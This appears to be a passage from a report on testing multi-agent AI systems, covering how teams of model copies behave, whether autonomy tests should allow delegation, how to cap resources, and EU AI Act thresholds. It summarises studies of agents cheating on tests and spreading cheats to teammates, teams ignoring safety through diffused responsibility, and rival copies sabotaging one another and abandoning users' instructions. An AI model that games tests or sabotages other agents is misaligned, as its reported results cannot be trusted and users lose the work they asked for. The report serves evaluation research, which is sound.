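Cheating affects an autonomy test most directly, because succeeding by cheating raises the score. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test's inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish properly.

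Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a file of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and the word "accepted" seems to have acted as permission. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Part of the difference between one agent and a team therefore came from the wording of the instructions, and a tester could have discovered this with a single copy. Permission doesn't explain all of the cheating, though, because even after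 an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated, perhaps because they had seen code that passed.

In larger experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled only the planted agents, so some of that gap may have arisen because neighbouring agents faced problems where cheating was similarly tempting.

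The behaviour did not spread to the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%, so most of the influence stayed in the context window.

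Cheating also fell, from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84, when an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat. However, once the file had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that the ranking of models may depend on the set-up, because another research group found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

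The 94% shows that a tester could not have predicted from one copy's 7% how the same weights would behave in a team under the same rule. It doesn't estimate how often working teams cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a faulty test.

Ideas seem easier to contain than cheats. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested goals and beliefs that lead an agent to pass them on to others. The researchers gave one agent in a team of six a belief in the supremacy of AI over humans. The belief spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection, and the paper calls the risk "real but currently limited". A cheat may spread more easily because it helps the agent with the task it already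 has.

### Nobody takes responsibility for the whole

Dividing a job can also weaken a model's attention to safety. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, set 12 tasks in which the profitable answer conflicted with the ethical one, such as raising a bank's profits from lending. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals than a single agent but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, some agents refused to take part or raised concerns, but the others stopped emailing them and carried on, whereas a single agent's refusal would have ended the job.

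With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and one of the two software tasks, but was as large as before in the other software task. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both arrangements.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues repeated the two software tasks with newer models. In one, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets. In the other, they built a news recommender that had to attract views without promoting misinformation. The table shows how far a team of one manager and eight programmers fell below a single agent on safety,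 measured by the share of sepsis cases caught or of recommended articles that were genuine.

| Model | Sepsis program (percentage points) | News recommender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A tester therefore couldn't have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's score, or even from the same team's result on the other task. Newer models don't reliably remove the problem. Opus 4.5 had almost no gap on the sepsis task in the earlier study, although the two studies organised their teams differently.

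Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one module, so the team was less likely to run the whole program on real data and discover how many patients it missed. Agents that did find the problem often left it for someone else. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety document worked best. Together these changes brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the single agent's level. They also mostly closed the gap on the recommender, but this evidence covers only Claude models.

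### Facts stay with one member

Groups can fail even when their members together have all the information they need. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and each member also holds a fact that points to the right one. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents choose between three destinations. All four know that the first can be reached by a bridge and has hotels ready with supplies. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Unless both share what they know, the first destination looks like a good choice.

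Across 15 models and 65 tasks in which the facts were divided among the agents, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once someone had mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others knew. A simple set of rules for the discussion improved the results substantially, so some of the weakness comes from how a scaffold organises the conversation.

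Anthropic ran a similar experiment in August 2026 with groups of four and two options, such as two candidates for a job. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of the other Claude models in 17 to 36%. These other groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts scored near 100% with every model. Testing one copy would therefore have shown the models to be nearly equal, although groups of Mythos 5 did far better than the others.

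### Copies make the same choices

Copies of a model differ only in their context and scaffold, not in background and habits as people in a group usually do. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. When it asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half of them chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

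A habit that might cause little trouble in one copy can cause a breakdown when many copies share it. In another experiment, Anthropic's agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They all began sending requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Similar choices also weaken the argument for parallel attempts. The hypothetical agent with a 14% chance of finishing an eight-hour job had a 53% chance with five independent copies. Now suppose that half the time all five copies take the same approach and so succeed or fail together, and the other half they are independent:

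(0.5 × 0.14) + (0.5 × 0.53) = 0.335

The group's chance falls to about a third, and it no longer has an eight-hour horizon. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents with the same base model may fail together.

Laboratory conditions may exaggerate the problem. Anthropic's agents all ran on the same model with near-identical instructions, and the company expects agents in the outside world to vary more because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. However, a tester who starts a hundred copies from one prompt reproduces those laboratory conditions.

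### Copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also tested copies with incompatible goals. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing their work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. A test with one copy would not have shown this behaviour, because there would have been no rival.

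Across 120 runs per model, most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Newer models seem to coordinate better, but Anthropic did not find that coordination improves steadily with capability. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The experiment is extreme, since an orchestrator would not normally give its subagents contradictory goals.

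### Whether test runs are independent

Runs that testers mean to keep separate can share information, as the cybersecurity tests of 2026 showed, so a "single-instance" score may partly reflect the behaviour of a group. Copies that make the same choices without sharing information don't cause this problem. Six separate runs that all fail in the same way still give a fair picture of what one copy does.

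Groups may also get more answers by cheating. In March 2026, Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions, with a better cheating detector. It flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent run and 3 in the best single-agent run. Both counts are small, and the 3 are only cases that an earlier check had missed, so the counts don't prove that the team cheated more often. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 questions, the team still got 8 right, and its score fell by about a quarter of a percentage point.

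### Forecasting a group from the group itself

Testers can test the group directly instead of inferring its behaviour from one copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. But a tester can't run a group in every situation it might meet, so it would help if the group's behaviour in ordinary situations predicted its behaviour in others.

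In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found a simple case in which a group behaved differently from a lone agent. Twelve copies of a small Llama model met in random pairs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and each remembered its last five meetings. A lone agent's dismissal rates for two of the alerts differed by about 4 percentage points, but in a group they differed by 28 points.

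Magistrali and Shani then predicted what would happen if k of the N agents always dismissed the alert. If the honest agents dismiss it at rate m, the share of dismissals that an agent sees is roughly:

share seen = ((N − k) × m + k) / N

In runs without attackers, Magistrali and Shani measured how often an agent dismissed the alert depending on how many of its five remembered partners had dismissed it. They used these measurements to forecast the dismissal rate under attack. The forecast is the rate m at which agents would dismiss the alert if they saw dismissals both from the attackers and from other agents dismissing at rate m. With four attackers, the forecast was 65.4%, and agents would see dismissals about 77% of the time. When Magistrali and Shani ran the attack, the measured rate was 65.8%.

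The same measurements also predicted how groups of 24 and 48 agents would respond. But the prompt rewarded agents for agreeing with their partners, the alert was a borderline case, and the model was far weaker than those that now run in large teams. In other settings, it may be harder to forecast the behaviour of one size of group from another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that a group's behaviour can change non-linearly with its size, in ways that depend on the model.

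## Should a test let a model delegate, and what should it count?

An autonomy test should report a model's scores both with and without subagents, because one copy's result is often a poor predictor of a group's. The scores are comparable only if the model can use the same total resources in both cases, so the tester has to decide what to count. Instances are the easiest thing to hide, though they are the obvious thing to count in a rule about copies.

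### The case for a ban

Banning delegation keeps the score close to a measure of the weights, which are what a developer releases. A single instance needs some software around it, but a team needs far more. Whoever builds the team decides which instances get which information and tools, and which can overrule others. These decisions can matter more than the model's ability.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three on a benchmark of customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy adviser answered questions about the company's rules. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed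 the basic technical checks, and tied in the other.

Part of the reason was a design flaw that kept the orchestrator from seeing the definitions of the database agent's tools. As a result, 13% of its orders to change a record named a tool that didn't exist, and only about a quarter of the orders went through exactly as written. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, 13 of 18 orders went through, but they did not repeat the main experiment. Another laboratory with a better team of agents could have got different scores from the same six models.

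Banning delegation also makes a test cheaper and easier to repeat. METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the work typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks and several people have to check the runs that may involve cheating. If each run used a team of ten agents, the reviewers would have ten transcripts to read per run. The agents could also learn cheats from one another, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

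The extra effort may also gain nothing. Anthropic has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams of agents, then find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well.

Supporters of delegation can reply that banning subagents doesn't isolate the model's weights either. METR's Triframe puts a committee of instances behind every action, and a tester who bans subagents still has to choose the agent's tools, its instructions and what happens when its context window fills up. If a model was trained to delegate, as Kimi K2.5 was, a ban also stops it from using a skill it was trained in. A laboratory that wants its results to be repeatable can publish the software for a team of agents as easily as for a single agent.

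Enforcing a ban on delegation also takes more than blocking the subagent tool. An agent with a command line, a network connection and an access key for the model could still write a script that calls another copy, so the tester has to take away the key as well.

### The case for allowing delegation

People who use these models will delegate, and they stand to gain more from it on longer jobs. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that human work seems to become easier to divide as it gets longer. Dividing up the debugging of one failing test doesn't help. A simple browser game that takes a day can be divided, but its parts keep affecting one another, so one person would probably finish it fastest. A month-long project splits fairly well, and a project that would take one person years should nearly always be split.

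Cotra, who works at METR, concludes that very few tasks are inherently year-long. If that is entirely right, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with manager agents assigning the parts and keeping records. A test that banned delegation would give this system a time horizon of 80 hours. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. A naive reading of the agents' time horizons would not have predicted this.

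In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that all of its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that takes months requires collaboration.

A test with a small fixed token budget can also underestimate a model's abilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that larger token budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. Newer models gained more because they could use a large budget to solve harder tasks. A single agent may run out of time before using such a budget, but a team can use it before the test ends.

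Cotra doubts the extreme version of the argument, though. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can complete without seeing the whole might be a two-month task. Two months is about 320 working hours, four times the horizon of an agent that can do 80-hour tasks. In that case the manager agent would fail before the workers started, so a test of a single agent still measures an ability that the team depends on.

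Delegation also has no natural limit. If a tester allows ten copies because users will start ten, the same argument supports a hundred or ten thousand, and the score increasingly reflects what the tester can afford. More copies may add less than their number suggests. In a note on optimisation, METR (2026) asks why an agent that can beat a human researcher with a budget of $1,000 can't be run twice for twice the gain. METR suggests that agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, which makes them strong at small budgets and weak at large ones. A second copy would then look for the same improvements that the first had found.

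### Delegation that the model chooses

Both sides of this argument tend to treat two kinds of delegation as one. In one, the scaffold offers a tool for starting subagents, and the model decides whether to use it, how many to start and what to tell them. In the other, the tester writes a framework that sends every task through the same planner, workers and checker, whatever the model would have chosen.

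When the model chooses whether to delegate, the test also measures how well it delegates and how well it judges when to work alone. A good delegator would have split up Kim and colleagues' finance tasks but worked alone to build the wall in their crafting game. Because the delegation tool is optional, a model that sees no use for it should score about the same as it does without the tool. If the score falls, the model has delegated badly, which is useful to know if a product will offer the same tool.

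If a test imposes a multi-agent framework, the model can't choose to work alone. Google's Gemini 3 Flash resolved 91.3% of the phone company's cases alone but 10.7% in the team that Yang and Shi built. The team ran out of tokens in 68% of its conversations, even though it could write four times as much as a fairly long single-agent conversation took. A test that reported only the team result would badly underestimate the model.

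Imposing a framework can also reveal ability that a model doesn't use by itself, as Sourati and colleagues' planner did for GPT-5.5 by requiring evidence. Anyone could build that planner, so a tester who wants to know the most that people could do with the weights should try similar frameworks. But this is a form of elicitation, and the score measures the model and the framework together. The tester should report this score on a separate line, describe the framework, and not use it to rank models.

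### Reporting both

Reporting scores both with and without subagents takes more runs and lets people quote whichever score suits them. A developer would pick the higher one to announce a product and might pick the lower one if a regulator asked. But if only one score is published, the test's designer has already made that choice for everyone. Publishing both lets readers see the gap, which is an estimate of what delegation adds if the budgets match.

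The gap still doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of making several attempts. In one controlled comparison reviewed in *PACE* (2026), covering 5,500 runs with 23 models, Ferreira and colleagues found that agents that debated often did no better than a majority vote among separate answers, given the same budget. In another, taking the most common of several answers matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. These tests mostly used questions with short answers, and it is harder to take a vote among a hundred different computer programs. Even so, a test that allows delegation should include copies that can't communicate, for at least one team size.

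### What to count

To compare the units that a rule could cap or report, suppose the shop with 60 branches gives its order formats to a lead agent. The lead uses 1 million tokens to study them and plan the work. It then starts ten subagents at once, each of which handles six branches and uses 1 million tokens. When they finish, the lead uses another million to combine their programs. Assume that every instance uses a million tokens an hour and that a million tokens cost $10.

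The shop could also run the ten subagents one after another. They would do the same work in the same words.

| Unit | Subagents all at once | Subagents one at a time | How to meet a cap on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances started | 11 | 11 | Clear one instance's window instead of starting new instances |
| Instances running at once | 10 | 1 | Run them in turn |
| Total tokens | 12 million | 12 million | Buy part of the work from a service with its own model |
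| Longest sequential chain | 3 million tokens | 12 million tokens | Add more subagents side by side |
| Elapsed time | 3 hours | 12 hours | Add subagents or use faster chips |
| Money | $120 | $120 | Use chips you already own |

A cap on the number of instances started would be the simplest to write. But a scaffold can stay within it and still give the shop the same programs by using one instance and clearing its context window between branches.

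A system can get around a cap on *instances running at once*, but the work then takes four times as long. (The table gives ten rather than 11 because the lead waits while the subagents work; a rule that counted idle instances would make it 11.) The cap limits how fast a system works, but not what it can finish. The shop might not mind getting its programs the next morning, but the delay would matter a lot to someone trying to break into a network before its owner repairs it. Chips four times as fast would bring the job back to three hours.

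*Total tokens* don't change when the agents take turns, so they are a better basis for a budget. But testers count different tokens. METR counts everything an agent reads and writes, Tran and Kiela counted only thinking, and Yang and Shi counted everything the agents wrote, including their messages to one another. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a team would have used most of a cap on all tokens to read the same instructions several times. At that ratio, only about 200,000 of the shop's 12 million tokens would be new text. With a model that reasoned before answering, the ratio was about 17 to one.

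The count can also miss tokens. If a subagent sends a question to an online research service that runs its own model, the scaffold records one short request but not the tokens the service uses. A deployer could move half of the shop's job into such services and report 6 million tokens.

The *longest sequential chain* is the longest series of steps in which each had to wait for the one before, much like the critical steps that Moonshot counted in training. In the shop's parallel run, it is the lead's 2 million tokens plus one subagent's million. A cap on the chain doesn't limit the number of copies. With a thousand subagents instead of ten, the run would use about a billion tokens and cost $10,020, but the chain would still be 3 million tokens long. A rule would also have to define waiting. When the subagents take turns, the ninth waits for the eighth but doesn't need anything from it. If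 waiting counts only when a step needs something from the one before, the chain is 3 million tokens whether the subagents take turns or run in parallel.

A cap on *elapsed time* favors large teams, which a rule about copies might be meant to limit. Elapsed time also varies with the company running the model, which is why METR doesn't report it. Still, time gives information that token counts don't. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), an analysis of a contest on industrial maintenance, reports that single agents handling work orders sent about 244,000 tokens per task and took 145 seconds. Teams on the contest's multi-agent tasks sent about 63,000 tokens and took 203 seconds. The tasks were different, so the figures don't show that teams need fewer tokens for the same work, but ranking the two by effort would give opposite results depending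 on whether effort is measured in tokens or time.

*Money* can cover things that the other units leave out. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human researcher and an agent would improve something by the same amount. It tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that a 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on runs, it put the agents' expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000.

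In most of those runs, experiments on rented chips made up 70 to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, since the agents had constant access to four powerful machines. But if tokens were only 10 to 30% of the bill, $120 of tokens would mean a total cost of $400 to $1,200, and a token cap wouldn't limit most of the spending. METR makes the same criticism of its time-horizon method, which doesn't fully specify how much computing power, time or testing an agent may use.

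Other testers already set budgets in money. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks in which an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training and data. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 45.4 points with $10 and 58.8 points with $200, while a human researcher raised it by 56 and 66.1 points. By Clark's description, the budget covers training and data, so a tester who wanted to limit delegation would also need to limit the agent's own tokens.

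The weakness of counting money is that prices depend on who is buying and when. Many companies charge less for text that a model has already read. Yang and Shi found from their bills that charging full price for all input would have overstated the cost of a Gemini agent by 42%. At the same discount, the shop's $120 would be about $85. A developer that runs the model on its own chips pays even less, and a $120 cap allows more work every time prices fall.

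If any of these caps applies to each run separately, a deployer can get around it by splitting the task. With a cap of 6 million tokens per run, a deployer can do the planning and run five of the ten subagents today, save the results, and finish the task in a new run tomorrow. The cap has to cover all the resources used on a task, including those used in earlier runs whose notes the agent can read.

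The most useful combination for a test is a cap on total tokens and a cap on spending, including spending on experiments. The tester can record the other units without capping them. Neither cap sets the number of copies, so the tester can find out how many the model uses well.

### Is a fresh context window a new instance?

An instance of a model is a text that a scaffold keeps extending, rather than a running program that a tester could point to. The model usually keeps nothing between replies, so the scaffold stores the text so far and sends it all again each time, which helps explain why an agent reads so much more than it writes.

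The scaffold can break the continuity of a model's context to varying degrees. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold may replace the oldest part with a summary. An agent may save notes to a file, clear the window and continue from the notes. It may also start a subagent with a short brief and wait for the answer. In each case the model continues with less of the earlier text, so there is no obvious line between an existing instance that has lost much of its context and a new instance that has been well briefed.

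A strict rule that counted every replaced window as a new instance would, oddly, treat the single agent that Sourati and colleagues had rewrite its memory after every step as a new instance each time. A lenient rule that counted one instance for as long as the same loop was running would count the shop's whole job as the work of one instance, even if the agent used one window to plan, ten for the branches and one to combine the programs.

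The difference can affect how well an agent works, but it matters much less for a cap, because a deployer can switch arrangements by changing the scaffold. A tester can report how many context windows were opened and the most that were active at once, and leave the word "instance" out of the limit.

### A sample protocol

The protocol below keeps the total budget the same and changes only the maximum number of agents. Each run gets 12 million tokens, or $120 at the price assumed above. The maximum is 1, 4, 16 or 64 agents, including the lead. The test has 100 tasks, half of which can be divided into parts, and the tester runs each task six times at each maximum.

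| Agents allowed | Tokens for each, if shared equally | Shortest time to use the budget | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 12 hours | 600 | $72,000 |
| 4 | 3 million | 3 hours | 600 | $72,000 |
| 16 | 750,000 | 45 minutes | 600 | $72,000 |
| 64 | 187,500 | 11 minutes | 600 | $72,000 |

The 2,400 runs would cost at most $288,000 in tokens, since some will finish early. That leaves out staff, the people timed doing the tasks, and any experiments. If the tasks needed as much experimental computing as METR's training contest, the bill could be between about $1 million and $2.9 million.

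The tester has to sort the tasks before seeing any results, and could do so with a measure from Ren and colleagues. They list a task's subtasks and the dependencies between them, then find the smallest number of workers that achieves 99% of the greatest possible time saving. Dividing that number by the number of subtasks shows how far the task can be split. Sixty equally long branches, each with its own format, need 60 workers and score 60/60, or 1. A repair in which each of ten steps reveals the next gains nothing from a second worker and scores 1/10. The tester puts tasks with high scores in one group and tasks with low scores in the other. Tasks that METR would count as a short task done many times can stay in the test, because the protocol doesn't convert their total length into a time horizon.

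For tasks that can be divided, the tester needs another measure of length. Cotra reports a METR colleague's suggestion to use the calendar time a large team of people would need. By that measure, a thousand one-hour problems count as about an hour.

The scaffold offers subagents as a tool, and the model can use fewer than the maximum number of agents. If a model is allowed 64 agents but starts five, the tester should report five.

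All the agents in a run should draw on one shared pool of tokens, so that a subagent with an easy branch leaves more for the others. In Yang and Shi's version, the software set aside tokens before each call, recorded what the call used, and told the agents to finish when the pool was nearly empty. When a run used up the pool, they scored it as it stood and labelled it separately from runs in which the agents did nothing. Their token count matched the companies' bills to within 1%.

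Large teams start at a disadvantage under this rule. If a task's instructions and files take 50,000 tokens to read, 64 agents that each read them once use 3.2 million tokens, more than a quarter of the budget. The tester shouldn't compensate for this, because the extra reading is a real consequence of using 64 agents. The time limit, however, shouldn't put a single agent at a disadvantage. A single agent needs 12 hours to use its budget at the assumed speed, and a six-hour limit would take away half of it, so the limit should be comfortably longer than 12 hours.

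Six runs per task and 50 tasks of each kind give only a rough score. If the results resemble those on METR's tasks, where GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest, the success rate for each group of 50 would be uncertain by about plus or minus 12 percentage points. Doubling the number of tasks and halving the runs of each would reduce the uncertainty to about 9 points with the same total number of runs, although somebody would have to write and time the extra tasks. Differences between team sizes should be more reliable than the scores themselves, because teams of every size attempt the same tasks.

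The tester can get scores at smaller budgets without more runs by plotting the score against token use, as METR (2026) did in its scaffold comparison. These scores matter because a ranking can change with the budget. *AgentBalance* (2025) scored multi-agent systems at four token-cost budgets and, separately, at four time budgets. Its system was the best on one benchmark at the tightest budget (71.9 against 61.8 for its nearest rival) but fell slightly behind that rival on another benchmark at the largest. Smaller-budget scores taken from a single long run are only approximate, though, because an agent that knows it has 12 million tokens may not hurry to finish within the first 3 million.

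Testing 16 copies that can't communicate, each with a sixteenth of the budget, would add 600 runs and $72,000. If they do as well as the team of 16, the team's gain came from making more attempts. A tester can pay for these runs by dropping the teams of 64, because in the simulations of Ren and colleagues the step from 16 to 64 barely changed the scores. The same simulator could help choose the tasks. Planning a job in the simulator took 1.3% of the tokens needed to do it in Claude Code, and the simulated scores tracked real quality fairly well (a correlation of 0.82 across six models, falling to 0.42 without one of them). It predicted real time and token use poorly, so it can narrow the list of tasks but can't replace the real runs.

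## What do laws, company policies and proposed limits attach their thresholds to?

Most AI laws attach their thresholds to a model, based on the computing power used to train it. That figure stays the same however many copies a customer runs. Company policies come closer to covering groups of agents, since some of their thresholds concern how fast a whole company's research is moving.

The table covers the European Union's AI Act, two American state laws, the federal testing framework of 2026 and the export list China proposed in October 2026.

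| Instrument | Regulated object | Threshold | Effect of running many copies of a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Model, through its provider | 10²⁵ operations of training, or a decision by the European Commission | None on the compute count, but it could support a decision |
| EU AI Act, rules for systems | System, mainly by its use | A listed use, such as border control | None, unless the use is on the list |
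| California's SB 53 | Model and its developer | 10²⁶ operations of training; the heaviest duties need revenue above $500 million | None for the person running them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model and its developer | Close to California's | None for the person running them |
| US testing framework | Model, before its release | Not public | None known |
| China's draft export list | Technology leaving the country | A place on the list | None for use over the internet |

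### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A scaffold and any team of agents it runs are therefore part of the system.

The EU AI Act doesn't define agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, expressed a similar view in April 2026, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that existing rules in principle address the risks of tool use and multi-step planning, but that in practice agents need separate analysis.

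The Act's rules for AI systems depend on what people use the systems for. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but no level of autonomy triggers a duty by itself. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and requires some providers to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. While preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would fall outside all of these categories. The shop's order-conversion team would be one of them, however many agents it had. A single agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk, although the high-risk requirements only start to apply in December 2027.

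Who builds an AI system affects who supervises it. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, exclusive responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes these as systems whose provider also developed the model. The AI Office could therefore supervise a team of agents that Anthropic builds on Claude, while a national authority would usually supervise a similar team that another company builds on Claude.

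### What the 10²⁵ threshold counts

Under the EU AI Act, providers of any general-purpose model must document it and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

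As of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the law's original threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as one of the most advanced unless its provider can show otherwise. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, the total includes work meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training and fine-tuning. It excludes the computing power customers later use to run the model.

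The difference can be large or small, depending on how you count. The Commission estimates training compute for many language models as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the numbers in the weights file) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The forward pass accounts for about a third of the operations in training. A model also runs a forward pass to write each token, so writing one token takes roughly 2 × P operations. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. If it used a trillion parameters for each token, the 130 billion output tokens would have taken 2.6 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of the EU threshold.

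Agents also use computing power to read. If those agents had read 57 tokens for every one they wrote, as the single agent did in Yang and Shi's pilot, and the computers had processed all of that text afresh each time, the total would have been about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids most of this work, so the real total was probably much lower. A law that counted the computing power used to run a model would need a rule for counting stored text to determine whether a run had crossed the threshold.

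### Designation and the remark about scaffolding

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria. They include the results of capability tests, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability", the tools it has access to, and its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have the model. According to the Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

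The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, says that a less advanced model can still be a systemic risk, and gives reach, scalability and scaffolding as possible reasons. This is the closest the Commission comes to recognising that someone could assemble a dangerous system from ordinary copies. But the remark is only explanatory, and Annex XIII doesn't list scaffolding among its criteria, so the Commission would have to treat it as part of autonomy, scalability or tools.

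Even if the Commission designated a model, the duties would sometimes fall on the wrong party. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a modest model with public weights as a team, and the team matches the most advanced models. The Commission could designate the model, but the duties would then fall on the developer that published the weights, not on the company that built the team. The developer would also lose the exemptions for open-source models and would have to wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment.

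In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. There are good reasons to review the threshold. The people who drafted the safety rules for these models had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A higher threshold would exempt more models, but it would still not depend on how people run them.

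### Can orchestration make a deployer the provider of a model?

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an outsider who modifies a model legally becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

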